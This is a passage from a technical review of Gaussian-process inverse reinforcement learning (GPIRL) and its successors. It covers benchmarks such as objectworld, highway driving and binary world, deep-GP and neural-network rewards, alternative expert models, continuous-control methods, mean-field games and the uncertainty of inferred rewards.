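Objectworld is a grid, 32 by 32 cells in the main experiments, with randomly placed objects that each have an inner and an outer colour. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a different random direction. The true reward is positive within three cells of outer colour 1 and two cells of outer colour 2, negative near colour 1 alone, and zero everywhere else. A weighted sum of features cannot represent this, because being close to colour 2 turns a penalty into a reward near colour 1 but makes no difference elsewhere.

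The continuous features are the distances to the nearest object of each inner and outer colour. The discrete version replaces each distance with 32 yes-or-no features, which indicate whether the object is closer than 1, 2, and so on up to 32. With two colours there are 4 continuous or 128 discrete features, and with twelve colours there are 24 or 768. The reward depends on only two of the distances, however many colours there are.

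The learners received between 4 and 128 example paths, each eight steps long. Levine and colleagues compared GPIRL mainly with three other methods. The first was Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method, which uses a weighted sum of features. The second was the same method with a prior that favours few non-zero weights. The third was FIRL, an earlier method by Levine and colleagues, which builds new features as logical combinations of old ones but assumes an optimal expert.

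With 16 or more paths, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one, including in the transfer environments. Sixteen paths contain 128 actions, so the expert had visited at most an eighth of the cells. With 32 paths, GPIRL stayed accurate as the number of colours rose to twelve. The other methods improved with more data but never matched GPIRL. FIRL learned an overly complicated reward under which the expert's mistakes would have been optimal.

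The comparison with the maximum entropy method is the most informative because both methods use the same model of the expert, so GPIRL's advantage must come from the form of the reward and the prior. FIRL differs from GPIRL in its expert model as well, so its poor results don't show how well logical combinations can represent the reward.

Levine and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for linear methods and generated the demonstrations from the same entropy-regularised policy that GPIRL assumes. The experiment therefore shows that GPIRL can recover a nonlinear reward from few demonstrations when its model of the expert is correct and its features include the relevant distances.

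### The highway task

The second task is a simulated three-lane highway. All other vehicles drive at the same constant speed, while the agent can change lanes and drive up to four times as fast. The true reward is the police rule described earlier, which favours speed but penalises speeding near police vehicles. The learners received between 2 and 64 synthetic demonstrations of 32 steps each on a highway 64 car-lengths long.

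With discrete features, GPIRL was modestly better than the other methods on the highway it was trained on, but much better on new ones. Levine and colleagues concluded that the other methods had learned reasonable rewards that depended on the wrong features, as in the example of the robot rewarded for being near the wall. With continuous features, the linear methods did badly even on the original highway. Results were similar for a related rule that penalised speeding in the right-hand lane.

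Levine and colleagues also collected between 2 and 16 demonstrations from human drivers in the simulator. GPIRL again recovered the intended policy more accurately than the other methods, and its learned reward correctly penalised speeding near police. Its scores were similar to those with synthetic drivers, which they took as a sign that their model of suboptimal behaviour is "a reasonable reflection of actual human suboptimality".

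The similar scores are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a learner can score perfectly even when the expert does not fit the model. For example, suppose a robot in a three-cell corridor goes right 80% of the time in every cell. With two actions, the entropy-regularised model requires the log odds of going right in cell 2 to equal the sum of the log odds in cells 1 and 3. The robot's log odds are log 4 in all three cells, so no reward can reproduce its behaviour. With equal amounts of data from each cell and no prior, the best-fitting reward gives probabilities of going right of 73%, 87% and 73% in cells 1, 2 and 3. But this reward is lowest in cell 1 and highest in cell 3, so always going right is optimal and the expected value difference is 0.

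The human and synthetic scores may also have been calculated differently. Levine and colleagues state on their poster that they measured the human scores against the stochastic policy under the true reward. That policy collects less reward than the optimal one, so a learned policy looks better when compared with it. The two sets of scores are comparable only if both used the same reference.

The human drivers were also demonstrating a rule that the researchers had specified. This let the researchers score the results, but it means the experiment tested how people carry out an assigned goal, not how they act on their own preferences. A more direct test of the model would compare its predicted action probabilities with what drivers did on held-out roads, and check whether drivers made mistakes less often when those mistakes lost more reward.

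### Binary world

In both of these tasks, the reward depends on a few features and is constant over large regions of feature space. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) introduced binary world, a benchmark without this regularity. Every cell of a grid is randomly blue or red, and a cell's nine features are the colours in the 3 by 3 block centred on it. The reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine are blue, −1 if exactly five are blue, and 0 otherwise.

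States with similar features usually have different rewards here. A block with four blue cells and five red ones has a reward of +1. Changing the colour of one red cell makes the reward −1, and changing one blue cell makes it 0. But two blocks with four blue cells each can differ in eight of their nine cells and still have the same reward.

A Gaussian process prior under which similar states are likely to have similar rewards is therefore misleading. Suppose GPIRL's kernel has a variance of 1 and a relevance weight of 1 for each colour, and the learner is given the rewards of all nine blocks that differ by one cell from a block with four blue cells. Five of those rewards are −1 and four are 0. The Gaussian process then predicts a reward of −0.77 for the block with four blue cells, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The true reward is +1, more than four standard deviations above the prediction.

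Changing the relevance weights doesn't solve the problem. All nine colours matter equally, so the learner cannot discard any of them. If it raises every weight to 10, the prediction becomes −0.03 with a standard deviation of 1.00. The kernel then treats almost every block as unrelated to the others, so it is no longer misleading, but the learner needs evidence about each of the 512 possible colour patterns.

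Wulfmeier and colleagues observed both problems. From 128 demonstrations, GPIRL recovered the correct reward for some of the patterns it had encountered but was inaccurate on new ones, and the reward it learned was too smooth overall. They also tested a method based on logical combinations, which did poorly too because it would need a separate combination for each pattern.

The difficulty comes from the features and from how the kernel compares them. If the designer supplied the number of blue cells as a single feature, it would have only ten possible values, and GPIRL would need only enough evidence about each. A kernel with a full matrix in place of the diagonal Λ could also represent the reward using the original features. If every entry in that matrix were the same positive number, the distance between two blocks would depend only on the difference in their numbers of blue cells. But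 with a full matrix, the learner would have to estimate up to 45 separate entries instead of nine.

### A Gaussian process on top of another

Jin and colleagues let the algorithm learn its own features by using two layers of Gaussian processes. The first layer maps the features of each state to a few hidden features, with a separate GP for each hidden feature. The second layer is a GP that maps the hidden features to a reward, and an entropy-regularised expert acts on that reward.

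In binary world, one hidden feature could be the number of blue cells. This number changes gradually as individual cells change colour, so a smooth function can represent it. The second GP then has to represent a function of this number alone that is +1 at four and −1 at five, which is easy with a short length-scale.

Let X be the original features and B the hidden ones. The model adds Gaussian noise with variance ν to B, which gives noisy hidden features Z. Both layers use inducing points. Y contains the hidden features at the first layer's inducing points, and u contains the rewards at the second layer's.

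Ideally, the learner would choose the kernels that maximise P(D | X), the probability of the demonstrations averaged over all possible hidden features and rewards. This average has no closed form. Jin and colleagues use variational inference, which replaces the posterior over the unknown quantities with a simpler distribution q. If h stands for all the unknowns, then

log P(D | X) = log ∫ q(h) [P(D, h | X) / q(h)] dh ≥ ∫ q(h) log [P(D, h | X) / q(h)] dh

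The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The learner maximises the right-hand side, adjusting q and the kernels together. With Jin and colleagues' choice of q, for n states and m hidden features, this becomes

log P(D | r̃) + log p(ũ) − KL(q(Y) ‖ p(Y)) − S / 2ν − (nm / 2) log 2πν

The log-likelihood log P(D | r̃) measures how well the reward r̃ explains the demonstrations, using the same expert model as GPIRL. The algorithm calculates r̃ by passing every state's mean hidden features from the first layer through the second layer's mean.

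The term log p(ũ) is the log density of the inducing rewards ũ under the second GP. Like the corresponding term in GPIRL, it penalises rewards that don't agree with the kernel, but here the kernel compares hidden features.

KL(q(Y) ‖ p(Y)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learned distribution of Y is from the first layer's prior. It is 0 if the two are identical. With one inducing point and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, a learned distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.1 has a divergence of 1.20. Reducing the variance to 0.001 raises the divergence to 3.45. This term therefore penalises hidden features that vary strongly, and also learned distributions with very low variance.

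S adds up the variance of the hidden features over all states. Part of this variance remains even if Y is known, because the inducing points don't fully determine the hidden features elsewhere. The rest comes from uncertainty about Y itself. Dividing S by 2ν makes the penalty for this uncertainty large if the model assumes little noise.

The final term comes from the normalising constant of the Gaussian noise. It favours a small ν, while the remaining-variance term penalises one. The two terms balance when ν equals the average remaining variance of a hidden feature.

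In this calculation, Jin and colleagues still use point estimates for the inducing rewards u and the noisy hidden features Z, and they keep GPIRL's assumption that the reward has no variance once u and Z are known. Only Y and B have distributions with nonzero variance. As in GPIRL, these simplifications avoid averaging the likelihood over many rewards.

As a result, the likelihood depends only on the means, and the uncertainty in the first layer doesn't affect it. The covariance of q(Y) appears only in the divergence and the remaining variance, and neither contains the demonstrations. So for given kernels and noise, the model is equally uncertain about its hidden features whatever the expert did. Point estimates also make the name "lower bound" slightly inaccurate, because a distribution concentrated on a single value has an entropy of minus infinity, and the formula leaves that term out.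 This doesn't change where the maximum lies, but the value there is not a true lower bound on the log probability of the demonstrations.

In principle, the model could predict rewards in a new environment by averaging over the hidden features, but Jin and colleagues found this computationally intensive and used point estimates there too.

The deep GP nevertheless did better than GPIRL on all three benchmarks:

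| Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|
| Objectworld | Lower expected value difference than GPIRL in training and transfer, with a clearer gap as demonstrations increased |
| Binary world | Both satisfactory in training; the deep GP much better in transfer |
| Highway | Closest to the optimal policy, and least likely to speed near police |

The binary world results support Jin and colleagues' explanation for the improvement. GPIRL could do well on the original grid by learning rewards for the patterns there, but a new grid contains other patterns. When they plotted the states by their hidden features, states with the same reward formed clusters, whereas states with different rewards were thoroughly mixed in the original feature space. On objectworld, the supplied features already separate the rewards well, so the improvement is harder to attribute to better features. The two algorithms also used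 different inference methods and kernels.

### Neural-network rewards

Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and kept the same kind of expert model. The network takes the features of a state as input and returns its reward. Training follows the gradient

∂L/∂w = Σ g(x) ∂r(x)/∂w

where w is a weight in the network and the sum runs over all states x. As in GPIRL, g(x) is the mismatch in visits to x, which Wulfmeier and colleagues calculate simply as the expert's visits minus the expected ones. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, provides the other factor. A penalty on large weights takes the place of the GP prior.

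Their main network had two hidden layers. They trained and tested it alongside GPIRL, using demonstrations from an optimal policy with 30% random actions. These experts don't fit GPIRL's model exactly, because they act randomly just as often when a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

GPIRL still did well on objectworld, and needed fewer demonstrations than the network to learn a good reward. The network caught up as demonstrations increased, with both continuous and discrete features. Both methods handled extra colours, although the network overfitted slightly more. On binary world the network was clearly better, both on the original grid and on new ones. A unit in the network's first layer can add up the nine colours, so the later layers can work with the number of blue cells.

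These results are consistent with the difference between the two priors. GPIRL assumes that similar states have similar rewards, so it needs less data when that is true and more when it isn't. The network has to learn more of the structure from the demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues considered the network's need for data unimportant for robots that collect data automatically, but it matters more if a person has to provide every demonstration.

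They also tested a network whose only input was which object or colour was present in each cell, without distances or counts. The first two of its five layers combined information from neighbouring cells. This network needed more demonstrations than the one with ready-made features but approached its performance. It therefore removes some of the designer's work if the states form a regular grid.

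The network also scales better, because the computation needed to calculate a reward doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations. In GPIRL it can grow, because Levine and colleagues placed an inducing point at every visited state, giving up to 1,024 points for 128 paths of eight steps. Both methods still have to solve the planning problem at every iteration.

*Watch This* (2016) later applied the neural approach to richer inputs, learning costs for planning paths through urban environments from sensor measurements. The expert model still limited the approach, however. According to *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), maximum entropy IRL is still hard to scale to complex, high-dimensional problems, even though some methods train neural-network rewards without computing the normalising constant over all paths.

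### More recent comparisons

Recent studies still use objectworld, but they tend to compare new methods with linear or neural-network rewards instead of GPIRL. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) define the reward of a state as −½d², where d is the hyperbolic distance between the state's features and a learned point. In hyperbolic space, volume grows exponentially with radius. On 32 by 32 objectworlds with 50 objects, their method had a lower expected value difference than the linear maximum entropy method and Wulfmeier and colleagues' neural network, including in four transfer environments. They cite GPIRL but did not include it in this comparison.

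Their result also illustrates that a low expected value difference is little evidence that the learned reward matches the true one. Their learned reward leads to good policies even though it falls continuously with distance from a single point, while the true objectworld reward is constant within each region and jumps at the edges.

Rusu and colleagues then modelled visitors walking through a ceramics gallery with 13 exhibits. The visitors' true reward is unknown, so the researchers could not calculate an expected value difference and instead measured how far simulated paths were from real ones. The hyperbolic method had the smallest errors and used 15 parameters, compared with 1,601 for the neural network. But the researchers trained the models on only 18 paths and tested them on 4, which is little data for ranking methods and puts a network with so many parameters at a disadvantage. GPIRL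 might do well with so few demonstrations, but they didn't test this.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) infers the rewards of several experts at once and also uses maximum entropy IRL as its baseline.

Oh's lecture slides in *Robot Learning* compare GPIRL with a method by Lee, Choi and Oh that predates the slides. The method extends the Gaussian process to learn from negative demonstrations, which show what not to do and so give information about low-reward regions that an expert avoids. In an objectworld example on the slides, the method reconstructs the reward more accurately than GPIRL when it has both kinds of demonstration. The negative demonstrations are additional evidence, so the example shows the value of that evidence more than it shows that one algorithm is better.

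## Other expert models and continuous problems

The Gaussian process prior does not depend on the rest of GPIRL, so other researchers have kept it and replaced the expert model or the planning step. A different expert model can make the most probable reward easier to find, or let the learner use examples of bad behaviour. Avoiding the planning step makes problems with continuous states and actions manageable.

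### An expert who never errs

In their first method, Qiao and Beling assume that the expert always takes an optimal action. The likelihood of the demonstrations is then 1 if a reward makes every recorded action optimal, and 0 otherwise. The posterior is the Gaussian prior restricted to rewards with likelihood 1.

If the learner knows the expert's action in every state, it can describe this set of rewards with linear inequalities. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and P_a the matrix for always taking action a. The values of the states are (I − γP_π)⁻¹r, which is linear in the rewards, and the expert's policy is optimal if

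(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a

These are the inequalities from Ng and Russell's algorithm. For a prior with mean μ and covariance K, the MAP estimate is the reward that satisfies them and minimises

½ (r − μ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (r − μ)

This is a convex quadratic program, so any local minimum is global and a standard solver will find it without restarts.

For a robot that always goes right in the three-cell corridor, the inequalities reduce to r₃ ≥ r₂ and r₁ ≤ 0.1r₂ + 0.9r₃. If the learner's prior mean is a reward of 1 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere, with independent errors of variance 1, the MAP rewards are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.49. The demonstrations shift the reward towards cell 3 only until going right is as good as going left in cell 1. Such a tie occurs whenever the prior mean violates the inequalities, because the closest permitted reward then lies on the boundary of the permitted set.

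The method also needs a prior mean that differs between states. If the mean is 0 everywhere, as in GPIRL, the all-zero reward satisfies every inequality and has the lowest penalty. Qiao and Beling use strict inequalities, which exclude that reward, but then no minimum exists because halving any solution lowers its penalty. Requiring a minimum margin between the expert's actions and the alternatives would solve this.

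Convexity depends on knowing the complete policy. If the learner had to infer the expert's actions in unobserved states, the values would no longer be linear in the reward. For those states, Qiao and Beling suggest averaging the transition probabilities over all actions, an approach they call naive. The method also shares a weakness with Ng and Russell's algorithm: a single mistake by the expert can rule out every reward except constant ones.

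### Noisy preferences between actions

Qiao and Beling's second method allows for mistakes and incomplete records. It represents the expert's behaviour in each observed state as a preference graph with two layers. The top layer contains the actions the learner treats as optimal, and the bottom layer contains the rest. The expert prefers every top-layer action to every bottom-layer action, and is indifferent among the top-layer actions.

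The probability that the expert prefers action a to action b is

Φ((Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This is a probit likelihood, which follows from adding independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² to both values. For two equally good actions, the method instead uses a factor of exp(−½(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))²), which is largest when the Q-values are equal.

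With two actions, the chance of choosing the worse one is:

| Gap between Q-values | Probit, σ = 1 | Entropy-regularised, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 27% |
| 2 | 8% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.7% |

The models assign similar probabilities to small mistakes, but a serious mistake is over 30 times less probable under the probit model. A single serious mistake in the demonstrations therefore has more influence on the reward inferred with that model.

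The graph does not record how often the expert took each action. If a robot goes right nine times and left once from the same cell, the learner has to treat left as either equally good or a mistake. The method also multiplies the probabilities of all pairwise preferences as if they were independent. With five equally good actions, a recorded choice gets a probability of (½)⁴, or 1/16, instead of 1/5.

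This method uses a separate GP for each action, so the reward can depend on the action as well as the state. Each GP has one length-scale for all features, so unlike GPIRL, the method cannot discard an irrelevant feature.

If the hyperparameters are fixed, finding the most probable reward is again a convex problem, because the Q-values are linear in the reward and log Φ is concave. The Q-values are linear because the learner calculates them by assuming that the expert follows the recorded optimal actions after the current one. In GPIRL, the later policy changes with the reward, so the log-probability of an action is the difference between two convex functions, Q and V, which can have several peaks.

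To choose the hyperparameters, Qiao and Beling average over rewards using a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. If r̂ is the most probable reward and U(r̂) is its negative log posterior without the normalising constants, the resulting objective is

−U(r̂) − ½ log |I + KΠ|

where Π contains the second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood. This avoids the kernel collapse that GPIRL has to prevent with an extra penalty. As K shrinks to zero, the determinant approaches 1 and the objective approaches the log-likelihood of an expert with no preferences, so there is no infinite bonus.

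Qiao and Beling tested both methods on grids with obstacles and a goal, where moves succeeded 65% of the time. Given a complete policy, both methods and Ng and Russell's algorithm found rewards that reproduced it. Planning was faster with the GP method's rewards. On a 30 by 30 grid, finding the policy took 35 seconds with the GP rewards, 64 with the quadratic program's and 75 with Ng and Russell's. Qiao and Beling suggest that their rewards give the planner useful feedback on the way to the goal.

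They then gave the learners incomplete records and tested them on 1,000 new grid problems. The GP learner reached the expert's goal more often than Ng and Russell's algorithm, especially when it had few demonstrations, and its results varied less.

In a second test, an underpowered car had to reverse up one side of a valley to gain enough momentum to escape up the other. The GP learner received the expert's actions in half the states, on grids of 60 and 120 states, and the car escaped in about as many steps with the learned policy as with one based on the true reward. The features were position and velocity, so each state without an observed action had close neighbours, which suits a smooth GP. Neither test included a method that modelled an imperfect expert, such as Ramachandran and Amir's or Ziebart and colleagues', so the tests do not show whether the probit model is better than those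 methods.

Qiao and Lin (2021) developed the approach further in *Gaussian processes non-linear inverse reinforcement learning*, again using preference graphs and convex optimisation. They state that it is easy to combine with learning unknown transition probabilities, and report better results than prevailing methods, from fewer demonstrations, in both discrete and continuous state spaces.

### Demonstrations of what not to do

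*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Choi and Oh, 2016) models negative demonstrations as coming from someone who deliberately does the wrong thing, such as steering towards the side of the road.

Each demonstrator has a proficiency l between −1 and +1, which the learner knows. The expert has a proficiency of +1. A demonstrator with a proficiency of −1 pursues the expert's reward with its sign reversed, seeking what the expert avoids. Every demonstrator acts on their own reward, following the same entropy-regularised model as in GPIRL. A leveraged Gaussian process links the rewards through the kernel

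k((x, l), (x′, l′)) = cos(π|l − l′| / 2) × k(x, x′)

where k(x, x′) is GPIRL's squared exponential kernel without the positional noise. The cosine is 1 for two demonstrators with the same proficiency, 0 if their proficiencies differ by 1, and −1 if they differ by 2.

Lee and colleagues keep GPIRL's zero-variance approximation and learn the expert's rewards at the inducing points. Under this approximation, a demonstrator with proficiency l has the expert's reward multiplied by sin(πl/2). Behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature, so a demonstrator with a proficiency of 0.5, whose multiplier is 0.71, acts exactly like an expert with a temperature 1.41 times as high. A demonstrator with a proficiency of 0 acts at random and provides no information. Proficiency is therefore a single signed measure of overall reliability, and it cannot represent a learner driver who steers well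 but changes lanes badly.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with GPIRL on a 32 by 32 objectworld with two colours. Both received the same total number of demonstrations. The table shows the average expected value difference over eight runs, where lower is better:

| Demonstrations | GPIRL | 10% negative | 30% negative | 50% negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
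| 40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 640 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

A small share of negative demonstrations helps most when data is scarce, and the advantage disappears by 640 demonstrations. The differences are small compared with the gap between either method and the linear maximum entropy method, which scored between 13 and 19. They are also noisy, since with half the demonstrations negative, the score rose from 0.17 to 0.43 when the number of demonstrations doubled from 40 to 80.

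All the demonstrators in this test had a proficiency of +1 or −1, so the test provides no evidence about intermediate values. The negative demonstrators also pursued the exact opposite of the true reward. Ordinary failures are different, as Lee and colleagues point out, because a failed attempt can contain a lot of good behaviour. For example, a driver who crashes while trying to park may have steered correctly for much of the attempt.

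### Continuous states and actions

GPIRL's planning step needs a finite list of states, which a car with continuous position, speed and steering does not have. Levine and Koltun avoid planning by considering only small changes to the demonstrated paths. They assume that actions have certain outcomes and that each task lasts a fixed number of steps. Without chance or discounting, the path form is a valid model of an entropy-regularised expert:

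P(u) = exp(R(u)) / ∫ exp(R(ũ)) dũ

Here u is the sequence of actions along a path and R(u) is the total reward along it. The integral covers every possible sequence of actions, so it is intractable in high dimensions.

To approximate the integral, Levine and Koltun expand R to second order around the demonstrated actions:

R(ũ) ≈ R(u) + (ũ − u)ᵀg + ½ (ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u)

The gradient g measures how the total reward changes with each action, and the Hessian H holds the second derivatives. The exponential of this quadratic function is a Gaussian curve, whose integral is known. Dividing by it gives the log-likelihood

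log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where d is the number of action values on the path. This is highest for rewards under which the demonstrated path is close to a peak, so that g is small, and under which the peak is steep, so that −H is large.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose a driver chooses only a distance u from the centre of the lane, with reward −½hu². Then g = −hu and H = −h, and the formula becomes the log density of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/h. If the driver typically deviates by 0.5 metres, the most likely h is 4, and if by 0.2 metres, it is 25. The learner infers how much the driver cares about staying in the centre from how consistently the driver does so.

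The approximation requires only that a demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. For example, Levine and Koltun describe a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. A method that assumes global optimality has to infer a reward that makes the poor route best, perhaps by penalising something along the better one. The local method does not consider the better route, so it ignores useful information if the driver chose the route deliberately.

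Calculating the likelihood directly takes time proportional to the cube of the path's length. Levine and Koltun reduce this to time proportional to the length by treating the effect of the actions on the states as linear near each path. They later published a correction on their project page because the paper indexes the equation for this effect incorrectly.

They developed a version with a linear reward and one with a GP. The GP version uses GPIRL's formula for the mean reward and can add a weighted sum of features to it. The likelihood depends on the slope and curvature of the reward, so the learner differentiates the kernel and the features. This rules out some features that suit GPIRL. For example, the slope of a yes-or-no feature such as "police within two car-lengths" is undefined at the threshold and zero everywhere else.

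Levine and Koltun tested both versions on a point moving in a plane and on simulated robot arms. The true reward penalised large actions and had a peak surrounded by four pits. When the demonstrations in the plane were only locally optimal, both versions still learned the correct policy, but the maximum entropy method on a discrete grid did not, regardless of the number of examples.

On a two-link arm, the linear version did well with a grid of 25 suitable features and needed fewer examples than the GP version. When the only features were the coordinates of the arm's tip, only the GP version learned the reward. The learned rewards remained almost as good as the number of links increased to eight, which gives 16 state dimensions. The maximum entropy method became intractable beyond two links.

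They also used the GP version to learn three driving styles from 13-second human demonstrations in a simulator with continuous steering, acceleration and braking. The true rewards were unknown, so they compared the learned driving with held-out human driving from the same starting positions:

| Style | Average speed, learned / human (km/h) | Time close behind others, learned / human (s) | Time close in front, learned / human (s) |
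|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 158.1 / 158.2 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 12.5 / 16.7 |
| Evasive | 150.1 / 149.5 | 7.2 / 4.5 | 3.7 / 2.8 |
| Tailgating | 97.5 / 115.3 | 111.0 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 7.0 |

The learned policies clearly reproduce the differences between the styles, although the tailgater is noticeably slower than the human.

### Learning values instead of rewards

Another way to avoid repeated planning is to learn the values of states and calculate the reward from them. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, represent the sum of the reward and the discounted optimal future value as one function, f(s). The reward is then

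r(s) = f(s) − γ maxₐ Σ T(s′ | s, a) f(s′)

In the corridor, f is the ordinary optimal value, which is 8.1, 9 and 10 in the three cells. The formula gives a reward of 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 in cell 3 and 0 in the other two. Every choice of f corresponds to exactly one reward and already solves that reward's planning problem, so the learner can adjust f to fit the demonstrations without value iteration. Li and Burdick use a Boltzmann-rational expert, but replacing the maximum with a soft maximum gives the entropy-regularised expert.

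They represent f with either a neural network or a GP. The GP version has the same structure as GPIRL, including inducing points and the zero-variance approximation, but places the prior on f instead of the reward. Other methods put the GP on the Q-values.

This change makes the prior harder to justify. States with similar features often have similar rewards, but their values also depend on what is nearby. Suppose the only feature in the corridor indicates whether a cell contains the charger. Cells 1 and 2 have the same feature, so f must be the same in both. Going left and going right from cell 1 then lead to equally valuable cells, so the learner cannot represent the robot's preference for going right, although a reward based on the same feature could. Levine and Koltun made a related objection to an earlier method that learned values, noting that good features for values are hard to construct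 and do not carry over to new environments.

However, the GP and the neural network were much faster with many states. For 9,025 states, one iteration took 12 seconds with the GP and 3 seconds with the neural network, compared with almost six hours for the maximum entropy method. With only 25 states, the maximum entropy method was faster. The implementations used different software, so the exact ratios mean little.

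Li and Burdick applied the approach to six patients with spinal cord injuries, who shifted their weight in directions given by a physician, with and without electrical stimulation of the spine. Each of the model's 80,000 states combined the patient's centre of pressure with its direction of movement. The researchers compared the learned reward with an ideal one for following the instructions. Stimulation improved the match in some directions and worsened it in others. They used only the neural network here, not the GP, partly because the GP's results depend on the choice of inducing points.

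### Kernel rewards without a prior

A kernel can also define the set of possible rewards without a prior over them. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) does this for large populations, such as drivers whose route choices affect everyone's traffic. In a mean-field game, each person responds to the overall distribution of the population instead of to particular individuals. At equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing their own behaviour, and the population's combined behaviour keeps the distribution constant.

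The learner applies the principle of maximum causal entropy, with the extra condition that the policy preserves the observed distribution. It matches the totals of the kernel's own features, of which there can be infinitely many. The resulting reward is a function in the kernel's space plus a separate adjustment for each state. In GPIRL's terms, the learner maximises the likelihood without the norm penalty.

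Anahtarci and colleagues prove that any point where the gradient is zero solves this problem, so gradient ascent cannot stop at a local maximum that is not a global one. GPIRL has no such guarantee even with a fixed kernel, as the earlier forking-road example shows. Their proof, however, assumes that the learner knows the population's distribution and the expert's feature totals exactly, and a finite set of demonstrations only approximates these.

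In their traffic example, drivers choose between a main road and an alternative at four levels of congestion. The table shows the probability of taking the main road:

| Congestion | Expert | Additive reward | Kernel reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 85% | 73% | 85% |
| Light to medium | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Medium to heavy | 45% | 58% | 45% |
| Heavy | 20% | 48% | 20% |

The additive reward has separate terms for congestion and route, so it cannot represent the drivers' change of preference, just as a weighted sum cannot represent "fast is good unless police are near". Its policy error was 11.60%, compared with 0.10% for the kernel.

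The comparison shows only that the kernel can represent such a reversal. Anahtarci and colleagues placed a kernel function at each of the eight combinations of congestion and route, which is enough to fit any policy. They acknowledge that adding interaction terms to the additive model would also have made a perfect fit trivial. They calculated the expert's statistics exactly, so the example does not test the method on small samples. With a small sample, the inferred rewards could also grow without limit, because there is no norm penalty.

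*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to experts who maximise their long-run average reward. Without discounting, each pass of soft value iteration no longer brings two guesses at the value function closer together by a fixed factor. Alkır and colleagues restore this property by subtracting a component that all the transition distributions share. The remaining probabilities add up to less than one, so they shrink differences between guesses much as a discount factor would. In simulations of malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the experts'.

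### Applications to driving, robots and animals

Driving research often uses simpler rewards than a GP. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes a weighted sum of features as a basic choice for predicting human driving. *Human-like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at the Intersection* uses inverse optimal control because the maximum entropy method's solution space becomes extremely large when vehicle states are continuous.

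GPs have also been used to model drivers without inferring a reward. DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression*, recorded drivers at unsigned intersections in a simulator and used GPs to model how they respond to the current situation. The drivers' responses are observable, so ordinary regression is enough, without planning. But like any policy learned by imitation, the model may not apply if the intersection changes.

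*Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators, an inverse reinforcement learning approach* (2021) models the reward for a robot arm with a GP, taking the hand's position as the state and its velocity as the action. It aims to learn which movements the user prefers with the help of error-related potentials, brain signals that occur when a person notices a mistake. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses a GP to infer the constraints that a demonstrator obeys. It uses random functions drawn from the GP posterior as well as the posterior mean, which makes learning more efficient.

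Animals' goals can also change during a recording. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, inferred rewards from mice hunting crickets and from mice learning a labyrinth. The hunting mice switched between a few objectives within a trial, while the rewards of the labyrinth mice changed gradually as they learned. The models predicted held-out actions in both cases. GPIRL assumes one fixed reward throughout the recording, so it would average over these changes unless the designer included time or the stage of learning among the features.

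## How uncertain the inferred reward is

GPIRL returns a single reward function, but anyone who acts on it also needs to know how far the true reward could be from it. "The GP's uncertainty" can refer to three different quantities, and GPIRL provides at most one of them, so the Gaussian process's variances don't automatically measure this possible error.

### What the GP's variance leaves out

Interpolation uncertainty is the variance of the reward at a new state given the exact rewards at the inducing points. The GP's prediction formula gives this variance directly.

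The demonstrations don't determine the inducing rewards exactly, because many combinations of reward values explain the demonstrations about equally well. This adds uncertainty to every reward that the learner predicts from the inducing rewards. The hyperparameters, which control how much one reward reveals about another, are also unknown.

Levine and colleagues find a single best value for each inducing reward and hyperparameter, so GPIRL treats these values as certain. It also sets the interpolation variance to zero during learning. A user can still calculate that variance afterwards, but not the uncertainty in the inducing rewards or hyperparameters.

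Ignoring uncertainty about the hyperparameters can make a learner far too confident. In the earlier driving example, the GP predicted a reward of 1 for speeding near police, with a standard deviation of 0, when the relevance weight of the police feature was 0. When the weight was 4, it predicted 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.79. A learner that settles on a weight of 0 is therefore certain that the reward is 1, while one that considers the two weights equally probable should predict 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.71.

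All this uncertainty is about a reward that is fixed but unknown. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) instead study a reward that varies randomly even when the expert takes the same action in the same state.

### Variances in the two-state example

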